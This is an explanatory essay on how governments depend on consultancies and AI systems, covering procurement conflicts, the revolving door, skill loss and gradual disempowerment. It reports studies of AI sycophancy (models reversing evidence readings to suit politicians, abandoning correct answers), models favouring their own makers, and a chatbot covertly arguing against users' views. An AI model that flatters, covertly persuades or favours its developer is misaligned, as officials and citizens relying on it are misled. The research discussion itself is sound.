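Betley and colleagues asked AI agents to pick the best of four answers labelled with the names of different models, although one model had written them all. On general questions, Anthropic's agent favoured the answer labelled as an older Claude model's, and OpenAI's favoured the one labelled as an older GPT's. Asking the agents to use only the information needed for a fair assessment removed this preference in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. Telling them to load only the questions and answers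 removed it in both. A department choosing a supplier could likewise remove bidders' names before an AI system reads the bids, a simple but partial remedy because some bids would still reveal who wrote them.

The name a government gives its own AI tool could also affect whose interests the tool favours. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models associated different companies with the word "good". When the researchers told models they were a fictional AI called Kingo, the models favoured the fictional company that had supposedly trained it. An assistant that runs on Claude but has another name in its instructions may therefore favour Anthropic less, though a test of word associations can't show whether its advice would improve.

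### Telling clients what they want to hear

The Australian state of New South Wales moved its railway assets into a new public corporation, which made the state budget look healthier. KPMG advised both the treasury, which wanted the plan, and the transport department, which had doubts. Brendan Lyon, the partner working for the transport department, told a parliamentary inquiry in 2021 that he had been pressured to change figures that cast doubt on the benefit. KPMG disputed his account. Research at the University of Bristol found that clients often don't want advisers to challenge them, and a firm that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid doing so.

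Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system tailors its answer to what the user seems to want. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes a small set of tests from 2026 that used requests like those officials might write. In one test, a policy analyst asked for replies to emails about AI regulation from two German politicians' offices. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported.

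The reply to Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD concluded that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU concluded that it favoured caution. Both expressed medium confidence. A minister from either party could have told parliament that an evidence-based assessment supported her position.

Naming a different politician could thus reverse the model's reading of the evidence, but the opinions in the emails changed too. Esken's email said her office supported strong regulation, while Merz's expressed concern about the burden on companies. The model may have responded to those opinions rather than to the names. It had also been told to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes sometimes made no difference or led the chatbot to point out that it was being asked to support an assumption. The tests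 show that a reversal can happen but not how often.

Larger studies show that AI models commonly agree with users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict, rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. Advice on a personal conflict is very different from a policy briefing, but participants rewarded flattery much as clients reward an agreeable consultant.

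That reward can shape the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The incentive that distorts consultants' advice is therefore also present with AI, and in this case a vendor traced the same distortion to it.

Changing an answer to suit the user isn't always harmful. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models, which are now old, changed their answers to match the challenge in 58% of cases. About three-quarters of these changes replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The rest, 15% of all cases, are more worrying because the models gave up a correct answer when the user challenged it.

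Flattery is easier to detect in AI than in a consultancy. An official can ask a model for the same assessment twice, saying once that the minister supports the policy and once that she opposes it. If the conclusion changes, the model is responding to the minister's opinion rather than the evidence. The official can also leave that opinion out of the request, although some guidance encourages officials to say whom a briefing is for.

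Leaving out names also helps with another problem that AlgorithmWatch found. A model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university institute, but at 0.58 when it was attributed to a Swiss foundation that opposes nuclear power. The model rated the argument as less credible because the foundation would normally argue against nuclear power. Many people would conclude the opposite, since an argument that persuades its opponents may be unusually strong.

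Outsiders can rarely check how ministers phrase their requests. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told a newspaper that he often uses AI chatbots, especially Claude, for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts he had written as minister, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role.

### Hidden slants and the rules against them

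Someone who controls a model could also deliberately slant it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how far this would change people's minds by giving 3,160 participants a chatbot for eight weeks. For some participants, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on a particular economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

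Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The gap was smaller on a finer scale of attitudes, but still about elevenfold (0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the strong effects seen in experiments have not appeared in everyday use. A drafting assistant that occasionally inserts remarks about tax is therefore unlikely to change the views of a whole civil service.

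A slanted briefing could do more damage. Officials ask about the policy directly, so the model can present far more arguments than when the subject merely comes up in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage over expert persuaders to how much information it supplies and how fast, and a briefing is mostly information. A briefing can also change a decision without changing anyone's opinion. For example, if a briefing on a hospital leaves out the option of repairing it, the minister may consider only closing or rebuilding it.

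President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires the models that US agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the rules, the vendor may have to pay for removing the system.

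Disclosure should help, since a buyer can at least read what the vendor told the model to do. But the order gives diversity policies as its main example of ideological bias, so the government has a large say in what counts as neutral. A vendor that wants federal contracts has a reason to build a model the current administration likes, which is the KPMG problem on a larger scale. A model could also pass every test for partisan bias and still favor its maker. Finke and Casper suggest that AI companies publish a commitment to impartiality about themselves, and a government could write the same commitment into its contracts.

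### Former ministers and the companies that hire them

People move between government and the firms that sell to it, a pattern known as the revolving door. In 2026, the Cabinet Office paid Jill Hatcher's coaching firm £70,000 to review how the civil service identifies talent. Hatcher had left a senior civil service post in May 2025 after 23 years, Markson reports. Her experience is a good reason to hire her. The general concern about such moves is that an official may favour a firm she hopes to work for, or that a former official's contacts may count for more than the quality of her bid.

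The same problem can arise with AI. A model never applies for a job, but the companies that make models hire people just as consultancies do. In October 2025, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft. ACOBA, the committee that then advised on former ministers' jobs, reviewed the Anthropic post. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) considered Sunak's decisions in office and the information and influence he might offer the company.

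Sunak's role was to give strategic views on the economy and geopolitics. He could not personally lobby the government for Microsoft or Anthropic for two years, according to PYMNTS. He planned to give his earnings to a charity he had founded (Business Today, *Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic as paid adviser*, 2025). Under the rules, the two years run from a minister's last day in office, so his restriction ended in July 2026. The former chancellor George Osborne had left office in 2016, so he faced no such restriction when he joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its work with national governments.

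Matt Clifford's case is more awkward because he meant to keep a public post. He had advised the prime minister on AI and was chairing ARIA, a public research funder, when Anthropic appointed him to a global lobbying role. Chi Onwurah, who chairs Parliament's science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between his two jobs, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by keeping him out of particular decisions. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) complained that British start-ups would now compete against the man meant to champion them.

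Executives also move into government without leaving their companies. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. The Army said they would not share information with their companies or work on projects that could benefit them financially. Those restrictions limit the obvious abuses, but the executives will still remember anything the Army tells them about what it will need in five years.

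Governments that never hire anyone from an AI company will probably understand AI badly, and none of these appointments is known to have changed a purchase. The revolving door also works differently with AI companies, because a former minister at a consultancy may help to write its advice, while Sunak has no part in what Claude tells officials. His influence, if he has any, would be on which models governments buy and how they regulate them.

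Personal contacts matter more when suppliers don't have to compete. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports that British public bodies have signed more than 280 AI deals without competition since Labour took office in July 2024. Good Law Project is a campaign group, but the figures come from a company that tracks procurement. They don't show that anyone won a contract through personal contacts, and some deals may have had only one suitable supplier. Without rival bids, though, it is hard to prove that the price was fair.

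### When consultancies sell the AI

Consultancies also bring AI into government. The Cabinet Office hired Guidehouse from 3 July to 26 October 2026 to support the cabinet secretary's plan to reform the civil service. The contract was worth £1.7 million, or about £100,000 a week. Markson found that it described the work only as "services furnished by specialist organisations" and listed three other consultancies as subcontractors, so the public can't tell how much of the work, if any, AI does. Guidehouse can sell the government both advice and technology. Guidehouse (2025) says it won places in eight categories of the government's main consultancy agreement, more than any other firm, and Guidehouse (2026) announced places in all six categories of an £18 billion technology agreement.

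Other contracts show consultants involved at almost every stage of adopting AI:

- **Strategy.** In 2025, the technology department hired a consultancy to write a strategy for adopting AI across the public sector, according to Tenderbase's *Provision of Strategic Consultancy for the Frontier AI Exemplar Programme* (2025).
- **Planning.** The Cabinet Office paid for Baringa to draw up a plan of AI projects for the body that compensates victims of infected blood, as Stotles' *AI Strategy Support* describes. Contracts Finder (2026) lists the contract at £599,000 for 12 weeks, awarded directly.
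- **Choosing a vendor.** The government's own procurement agency hired consultants to find uses for AI, with an option to have them assess four vendors and draw up a shortlist, according to Stotles' *Provision of Accelerating AI-Enablement at the GCA*.
- **Building.** AlgorithmWatch says that Accenture partly developed Redbox, although the tool's public record lists no outside supplier.

Many large consultancies have commercial ties to the AI companies whose products they may be asked to judge. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that Deloitte would give Claude to more than 470,000 staff, and in February 2026 OpenAI formed alliances with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to help organisations adopt its AI agents.

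Consultancies' partnerships with AI developers have benefits, because a firm that has installed a system fifty times knows what goes wrong. They also revive an old problem in consultancy, which is that advisers can profit from what they recommend. A firm paid £50,000 to compare four AI models has a strong incentive to recommend its partner's model if installing it would earn the firm £500,000. A department can ask bidders to declare such ties and can bar whoever writes the shortlist from the installation work.

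Earlier changes in government technology suggest that a new kind of supplier doesn't necessarily replace the old one. *The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 45 senior people in the United States, Australia and Britain. Until about 2010, these governments depended heavily on large contractors that built and ran their computer systems. One contract with Capgemini and Fujitsu accounted for 84% of the British tax authority's spending on technology. Silicon Valley firms then reduced this dependence by selling cloud computing and AI, but governments ended up "co-dependent on two sets of commercial actors".

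Departments could come to depend on consultancies and AI vendors in the same way. If consultants choose a department's model, write its prompts and connect the model to the case files, the department may need them again when it wants a different model. AI could also reduce the need for consultants. Consult, for example, sorts public responses that a department might otherwise have paid a firm to read. The outcome depends largely on whether the department's own staff know enough to choose and run the system. *Ministers agree £456m contracts for civil service training* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Cabinet Office awarded KPMG and EY contracts worth up to £456 million to train civil servants in skills that include AI. Both firms sell AI services, so they may teach officials how to buy AI while hoping to sell it to them.

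## Whether government can take the work back

To take work back from a supplier, a government has to find people to hire, train them, and start paying them before it can stop paying the supplier. Several governments have tried this with consultancies. Taking work back from AI systems may be harder, because in time there may be fewer people anywhere who know how to do the work.

### Britain's promise to halve its spending

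In her first speech to Parliament as Chancellor, Rachel Reeves said she would immediately stop all non-essential consultancy spending and halve total consultancy spending in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office. By November 2024, ministers were promising to save "over £1.2bn by 2026", Civil Service World reported. City AM's *Reeves’ £1.2bn consultancy savings plan in doubt, watchdog warns* reports that the Cabinet Office says it met its target of saving £550 million in 2024-25, but the article also cites Tussell data showing spending going up.

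The main finding of the Public Accounts Committee's *Government's use of external consultants* (2026) is that the Cabinet Office and the Treasury lack accurate data on consultancy spending and so cannot set meaningful targets for reducing it. Computer Weekly quotes this finding in *Whitehall unable to reduce consultancy spend amid digital skills shortages*. The committee's announcement, carried in Wired-Gov's *Chancellor's pledge to cut billions in govt's consultancy spending in doubt*, also questions whether halving the spending is an effective way to save £1.2 billion.

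The figures for 2022-23 show why a target needs consistent data. Using Jaggaer's £2.23 billion as the starting point and the Treasury's £1.36 billion as the result would give a 39% cut when nothing had changed. A mistake this crude is unlikely, but a department makes a small version of it whenever it reclassifies a contract.

The cut would be difficult even with perfect data. Clive Betts, speaking for the committee, said consultancy was "wound so tightly into how departments run their contracted-out work" that reducing it would be hard. Departments have been buying more help with cloud computing, cyber security and AI, and those with many old computer systems may struggle to replace them without outside specialists. A minister can stop a contract in a day, but finding someone who can safely move a benefits database may take a year, during which the old system keeps running.

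### What it takes to bring work in-house

Whether a department saves money by hiring depends on how often it needs the skill. Suppose an employed specialist costs £90,000 a year, including pension and overheads, and an equally good consultant costs £1,000 a day. The employee is cheaper if the department would otherwise buy more than 90 days of consultancy a year. For a single 30-day job, the consultant is much cheaper. The National Audit Office tells public bodies to start by assuming their own staff are the best choice, and to plan ahead so they don't have to buy help at short notice.

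Departments can also learn from consultants during a project. The auditors want contracts to specify which skills civil servants will acquire, and want the teaching to continue throughout the job. Mixed teams of consultants and civil servants can deepen dependence if nobody writes anything down, but the safety regulator told the auditors it had great success with one when it set up a team to regulate building safety. If civil servants learn enough on such a project, the department may not need to buy that skill again.

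An Australian government audit in 2023 found that the public service had spent A$20.8 billion on external labour in 2021-22. That paid for the equivalent of almost 54,000 full-time staff, more than a third of the number the public service employed directly. External labour here covers contractors, agency staff and outsourced services as well as consultants. The government then set up its own consultancy, Australian Government Consulting, and told agencies to return their core work to public servants.

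A headcount of external workers shows how many people a government would have to find to replace them, which spending figures do not. If that number later fell, it would show that work had moved, but not that the public service was doing it better or more cheaply. The closest evidence of a financial result is still France's reported saving, which is subject to the same doubt about how ministries classified their contracts.

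### When nobody is left to hire

These governments could all hire back the skills they needed. A department that can no longer forecast pension costs can recruit a forecaster from a consultancy, perhaps one who used to work there, though it will probably have to pay her more than before. Using consultancies moves skills to a different employer, where people keep practising them and teaching them to beginners.

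When organisations delegate the same work to AI, their staff can all lose practice at it at the same time. If ministries, banks and consultancies all use AI to forecast pension costs, none of them needs to train forecasters. A department that later wants to employ forecasters again may find that its former suppliers have none available.

Such a loss might appear slowly, and a country could take a long time to repair it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people can do a certain kind of work, 4% of them retire or leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. When the country decides to rebuild, every ten practitioners can train one newcomer a year, but 4% still leave, so the pool grows by 6% a year.

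| Years without training | People who can still do the work | Years needed to return to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 665 | 7 |
| 20 | 442 | 14 |

After ten years, two-thirds of the experts remain, and an employer might not notice a problem. The example optimistically treats them all as fully skilled, but people who have spent those years supervising AI may have lost some ability, as the earlier model of practice suggests. If the AI then failed, every employer would be bidding for the same 442 people.

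In other respects the example is too pessimistic. Some people would still learn the work out of interest or because their employer required it. Retired experts could return for a while, and AI could be a patient teacher. The AI system would also still have the skill, so a shortage of human forecasters would do harm mainly if the supplier withdrew the system or someone had to check its forecasts.

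The supply of skilled people could decline before AI is able to do their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A student who expects AI to take over tax law has less reason to study it, and a firm that expects the same has less reason to train new lawyers. The resulting shortage of tax lawyers makes AI more necessary. Even a wrong forecast about AI could therefore leave a country short of skilled people.

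### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues, whose concern extends well beyond skills, argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them, and that AI could remove that need. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow and effectively permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could happen without any AI seizing power.

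Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interests. One is deliberate, as when people vote or boycott a company. The other comes from the institution's reliance on human work. A state needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its decisions. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more inclusive. A government that wanted educated workers had to build schools, and one that wanted willing soldiers had reason to give them political rights.

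A government funded mainly by oil does not need to tax its people much, so it can take less notice of them. Political scientists call such countries rentier states. If AI companies came to provide most of its revenue and AI systems did most of its work, any government might end up in the same position, and its elections could continue while mattering less and less.

Officials and soldiers provide another check, because they can question an order or refuse it. Hiring consultants leaves much of this check intact. Consultants pay taxes and vote, and they can tell an inquiry what they know, as Brendan Lyon did when he described the pressure on him at KPMG. A government that replaces its officials with consultants still depends on people, so the consultancy record can't confirm or refute this part of the argument.

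The argument has weak points. The Robodebt scheme ran for years even though people staffed it at every level and lawyers warned that it was inconsistent with the law, so human participation is not a dependable check. Income from resources also does not always make a government ignore its citizens. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably helped by the strong democratic institutions it already had. A country with good courts and a free press might handle AI revenue similarly. The comparison with oil applies only if AI replaces wages as the main source of tax, which has not happened.

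*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a loss of control that can happen without any change in who pays taxes. After a rebellion in the eighth century, China's Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than their civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. He kept the right to decide everything, but he based his decisions on what they showed him.

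An AI system that selects and summarises a minister's papers is in a similar position. Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu interprets this to mean that such governments can deal with failures internally before the public hears of them. They may instead have fewer failures, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right from records of only the failures that became public.

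*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the worry to AI far more capable than today's. It argues that each time an institution bypasses its people, they lose some of their ability to judge, until they can no longer contest a decision even though they still have formal authority. This is the hollowing-out argument about consultancies, applied to a whole society. The argument is theoretical, and even the evidence that consultancies hollow out government is thin.

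### Replies to Kulveit and colleagues

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a few people would probably gain power while most lost it. He asks how the heads of governments and AI companies would lose control if AI systems do what their owners want. He accepts that a state might care less about citizens whose work it no longer needs. But he guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does as it should, is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

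That is little comfort to a citizen who doesn't run a government or an AI company. Davidson points out that people could still own shares, and that governments could tax income from AI and give people the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the tax proposal, arguing that the state used to depend on people's taxes but has power over people who live on its payments. Continued payments would then depend on the political influence that people might be losing.

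Davidson also denies that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and AI that shared human aims might govern better. The same applies to smaller tasks. If an AI system settled benefit claims faster and more accurately than officials do, keeping the work with officials to preserve their skills would mean more delays and mistakes for claimants, and would be justified only if the precaution were worth that harm.

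Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. All their feedback loops make the problem worse. Jedlička argues that people form movements, strike, vote for different parties and resist what they see as a threat. He therefore expects many reversals rather than a steady decline, but he does not predict a happy ending, since such conflicts could themselves be dangerous.

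Davidson also replies that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. They will understand it better once it has begun, and more powerful AI could help them. This is a fair reason not to design a complete solution today, but it is less convincing when the problem is a loss of skills. A country could take many years to notice the loss and many more to train new people, as in the example of the shrinking pool.

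*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation, in which people let others decide things but can still change the rules or take back the authority, from dangerous delegation, in which they permanently lose every realistic way to do so. By that standard, a department that uses AI for nearly all its work may be safe if it can still stop, while one that uses AI for a single vital service may not be if it can't.

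### What governments have announced

In May 2026, New Zealand's government announced a plan to cut 8,700 public service jobs while adopting AI, and Canada has a similar plan. A government can abandon such a plan at its next budget more easily than it can reassemble a team whose members have found other jobs. How much a cut makes it harder to take work back also depends on which jobs go. Governments often shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, which avoids redundancy payments but falls hardest on people starting their careers.

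In July 2026, Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* attacked the "AI-enabled" restructure of Britain's Department for Business and Trade, complaining of change "by stealth" and arguing that ministries should carry out reform with their staff. The department had adapted its own version of Redbox. Keeping the people who understand that tool could make the department less dependent on suppliers, while losing them would make it more dependent.

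Antonia Romeo, who heads the British civil service as Cabinet Secretary, added leading the adoption of AI to her published objectives in early November (Hill, 2026, *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall*). In her annual lecture at the London School of Economics on 10 November, *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026), she said that the future civil service "must look very different" from today's and that a major transformation had begun.

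So far Romeo has set an objective and given a speech. Hill says civil servants are tired of reforms that deliver less than they promise. The Institute for Government's *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric* makes a similar point about her warning that the service stands on a "burning platform". If past reforms are any guide, AI may change government more slowly than its promoters or critics expect, which would at least leave more time to protect skills.

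### How AI could rebuild what government lost

AI could instead help governments do without consultants. British ministers hoped for this when they launched Redbox, Consult and Parlex, part of a set of AI tools called Humphrey. The set also included Lex, a legal research tool, according to London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency*.

Many departments hire a firm because they have too few analysts, even though their officials understand the subject well. Suppose a consultancy charges £250,000 for a study that occupies five of its analysts for ten weeks. If two officials who each cost £75,000 a year could do it with AI in the same time, their time would cost about £34,000. The knowledge would also stay in the department. Mazzucato and Collington's loop could then reverse, because officials who do more of the work would learn more from it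 and need to buy less. The English hospitals with more internal consultants among their managers did spend less on outside ones.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) also think that very capable AI could strengthen the state, but worry that it might strengthen surveillance too. They cite an experiment with more than 750 management consultants in which AI helped people complete 12.2% more tasks and raised the quality of their work by over 40%, but made them worse at tasks beyond the AI's abilities. AI helps consultants as well as officials, so a department will not necessarily catch up with the firms. However, it no longer has to employ as many people for a large piece of analysis.

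More analysis is useful only if a government can act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used AI to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it identified did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for following up, so its response was slow and inconsistent. A consultancy might have helped with the procedure. AI could suggest one too, but someone with authority would still have to get several teams to adopt it.

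The savings measured so far are small compared with Britain's target. The government says analysing a consultation usually costs £100,000. Even if Consult saved that full amount each time, it would have to process 6,800 consultations a year to save half of the Treasury's £1.36 billion. The government holds far fewer than that, and some of the £100,000 pays for officials' time. Large savings would have to come from the digital and project work that makes up much of the consultancy bill. Computer Weekly reports that the Cabinet Office told MPs it does not expect AI to replace consultants fully.

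Government-wide figures are larger but harder to attribute. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports total savings of £16 billion, with £9.2 billion from efficiencies and £7.2 billion from other savings, such as dropping planned projects. The health department accounts for 63% of the total. A department's total can't show how much came from AI or from hiring fewer consultants. In *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, the Institute for Government urged the government to explain where the money came from.

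A rise in software spending might also offset a fall in consultancy spending. The government cannot rule this out, because it says its financial systems do not let it publish yearly figures for digital spending, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). In its June report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), the committee dismissed a "supposed" saving of £45 billion a year from digitisation as hype. It also found that the public sector relied on a few large technology companies and had too few people with the right skills.

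The history of Humphrey supports both forecasts. A small government team built useful tools quickly, as the optimists would expect. The government then closed Redbox and Parlex when it could get similar tools from vendors. That may have been good value, but a team loses practice when it stops building software. The government has since agreed to write a strategy for ending its dependence on particular vendors, partly by strengthening its own staff, but this has not yet shown results.

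### What it costs to keep the option open

A department can use AI heavily and still protect its ability to stop using it. The cost of doing so depends on how much the AI helps. As a rough, invented example, suppose a team of 20 analysts costs £75,000 a person, or £1.5 million a year. If AI doubles each analyst's output, the department could cut the team to ten and save £750,000 a year, ignoring the price of the AI. The table shows what it might spend on precautions.

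| Precaution | What it preserves | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work without AI for a tenth of their time | The ability to do the work | £40,000 |
| The department keeps two extra specialists | People who can judge hard cases and train others | £150,000 |
| The team turns off the AI for two days a year | A fallback that staff have tried | £4,000 |

Together these use up about a quarter of the saving. A department under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to skip them because they produce nothing visible in a normal year. A benefits agency that must pay people every week has the strongest reason to keep them.

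Practising without AI reduces output only a little because people still produce something while they practise. An analyst who works half as fast without AI loses half a day's output for each day of practice. Even if AI made her ten times faster, the team would lose at most a tenth of its output by practising for a tenth of the time. In the earlier model of skill, though, that was too little practice to keep an expert's ability from fading. Departments would do better to reserve practice time for difficult cases and give beginners a larger share.

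Retaining specialists is the most expensive precaution and the closest to the National Audit Office's advice on consultants, which is to invest in keeping civil servants with specialist skills. The specialists need real work to do, because two experts who sit waiting for an emergency will get bored and leave, or lose the skill that made them worth keeping. They could check a sample of the AI's output, take the cases it handles badly and teach recruits, but they could not run the service alone.

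The rehearsal would probably show that the team cannot provide normal service without AI. Counting practice time and the specialists, the team now has about 12.5 full-time posts, so without AI it can do a little over 60% of what the original 20 did. Its fallback plan therefore has to set out in advance which work it would drop, and the two-day rehearsal will show whether that choice is sensible. The public may wait longer for claims on those days, so the team should pick a quiet week.

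Niu recommends "auditable friction", which means deliberately slowing some decisions and recording how the system prepared them. A department could log which documents the AI showed an official, which it left out, and what happened when somebody disagreed. These records would help people relearn the work later because they would show how each decision was made. Approvals would take longer, though, and somebody would have to read the logs.

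None of this can maintain the wider pool of skilled people if other employers stop training. Each employer would rather let others pay to train beginners, then hire them once they are useful. Government is large enough to keep some entry-level jobs open anyway. Romeo joined the civil service in 2000 as a temporary economist on a one-year contract and never left. Ten such recruits at £45,000 each would cost £450,000 a year, and AI could probably do much of their first year's work for far less. Some of them would later leave for consultancies, but the government could hire them back.
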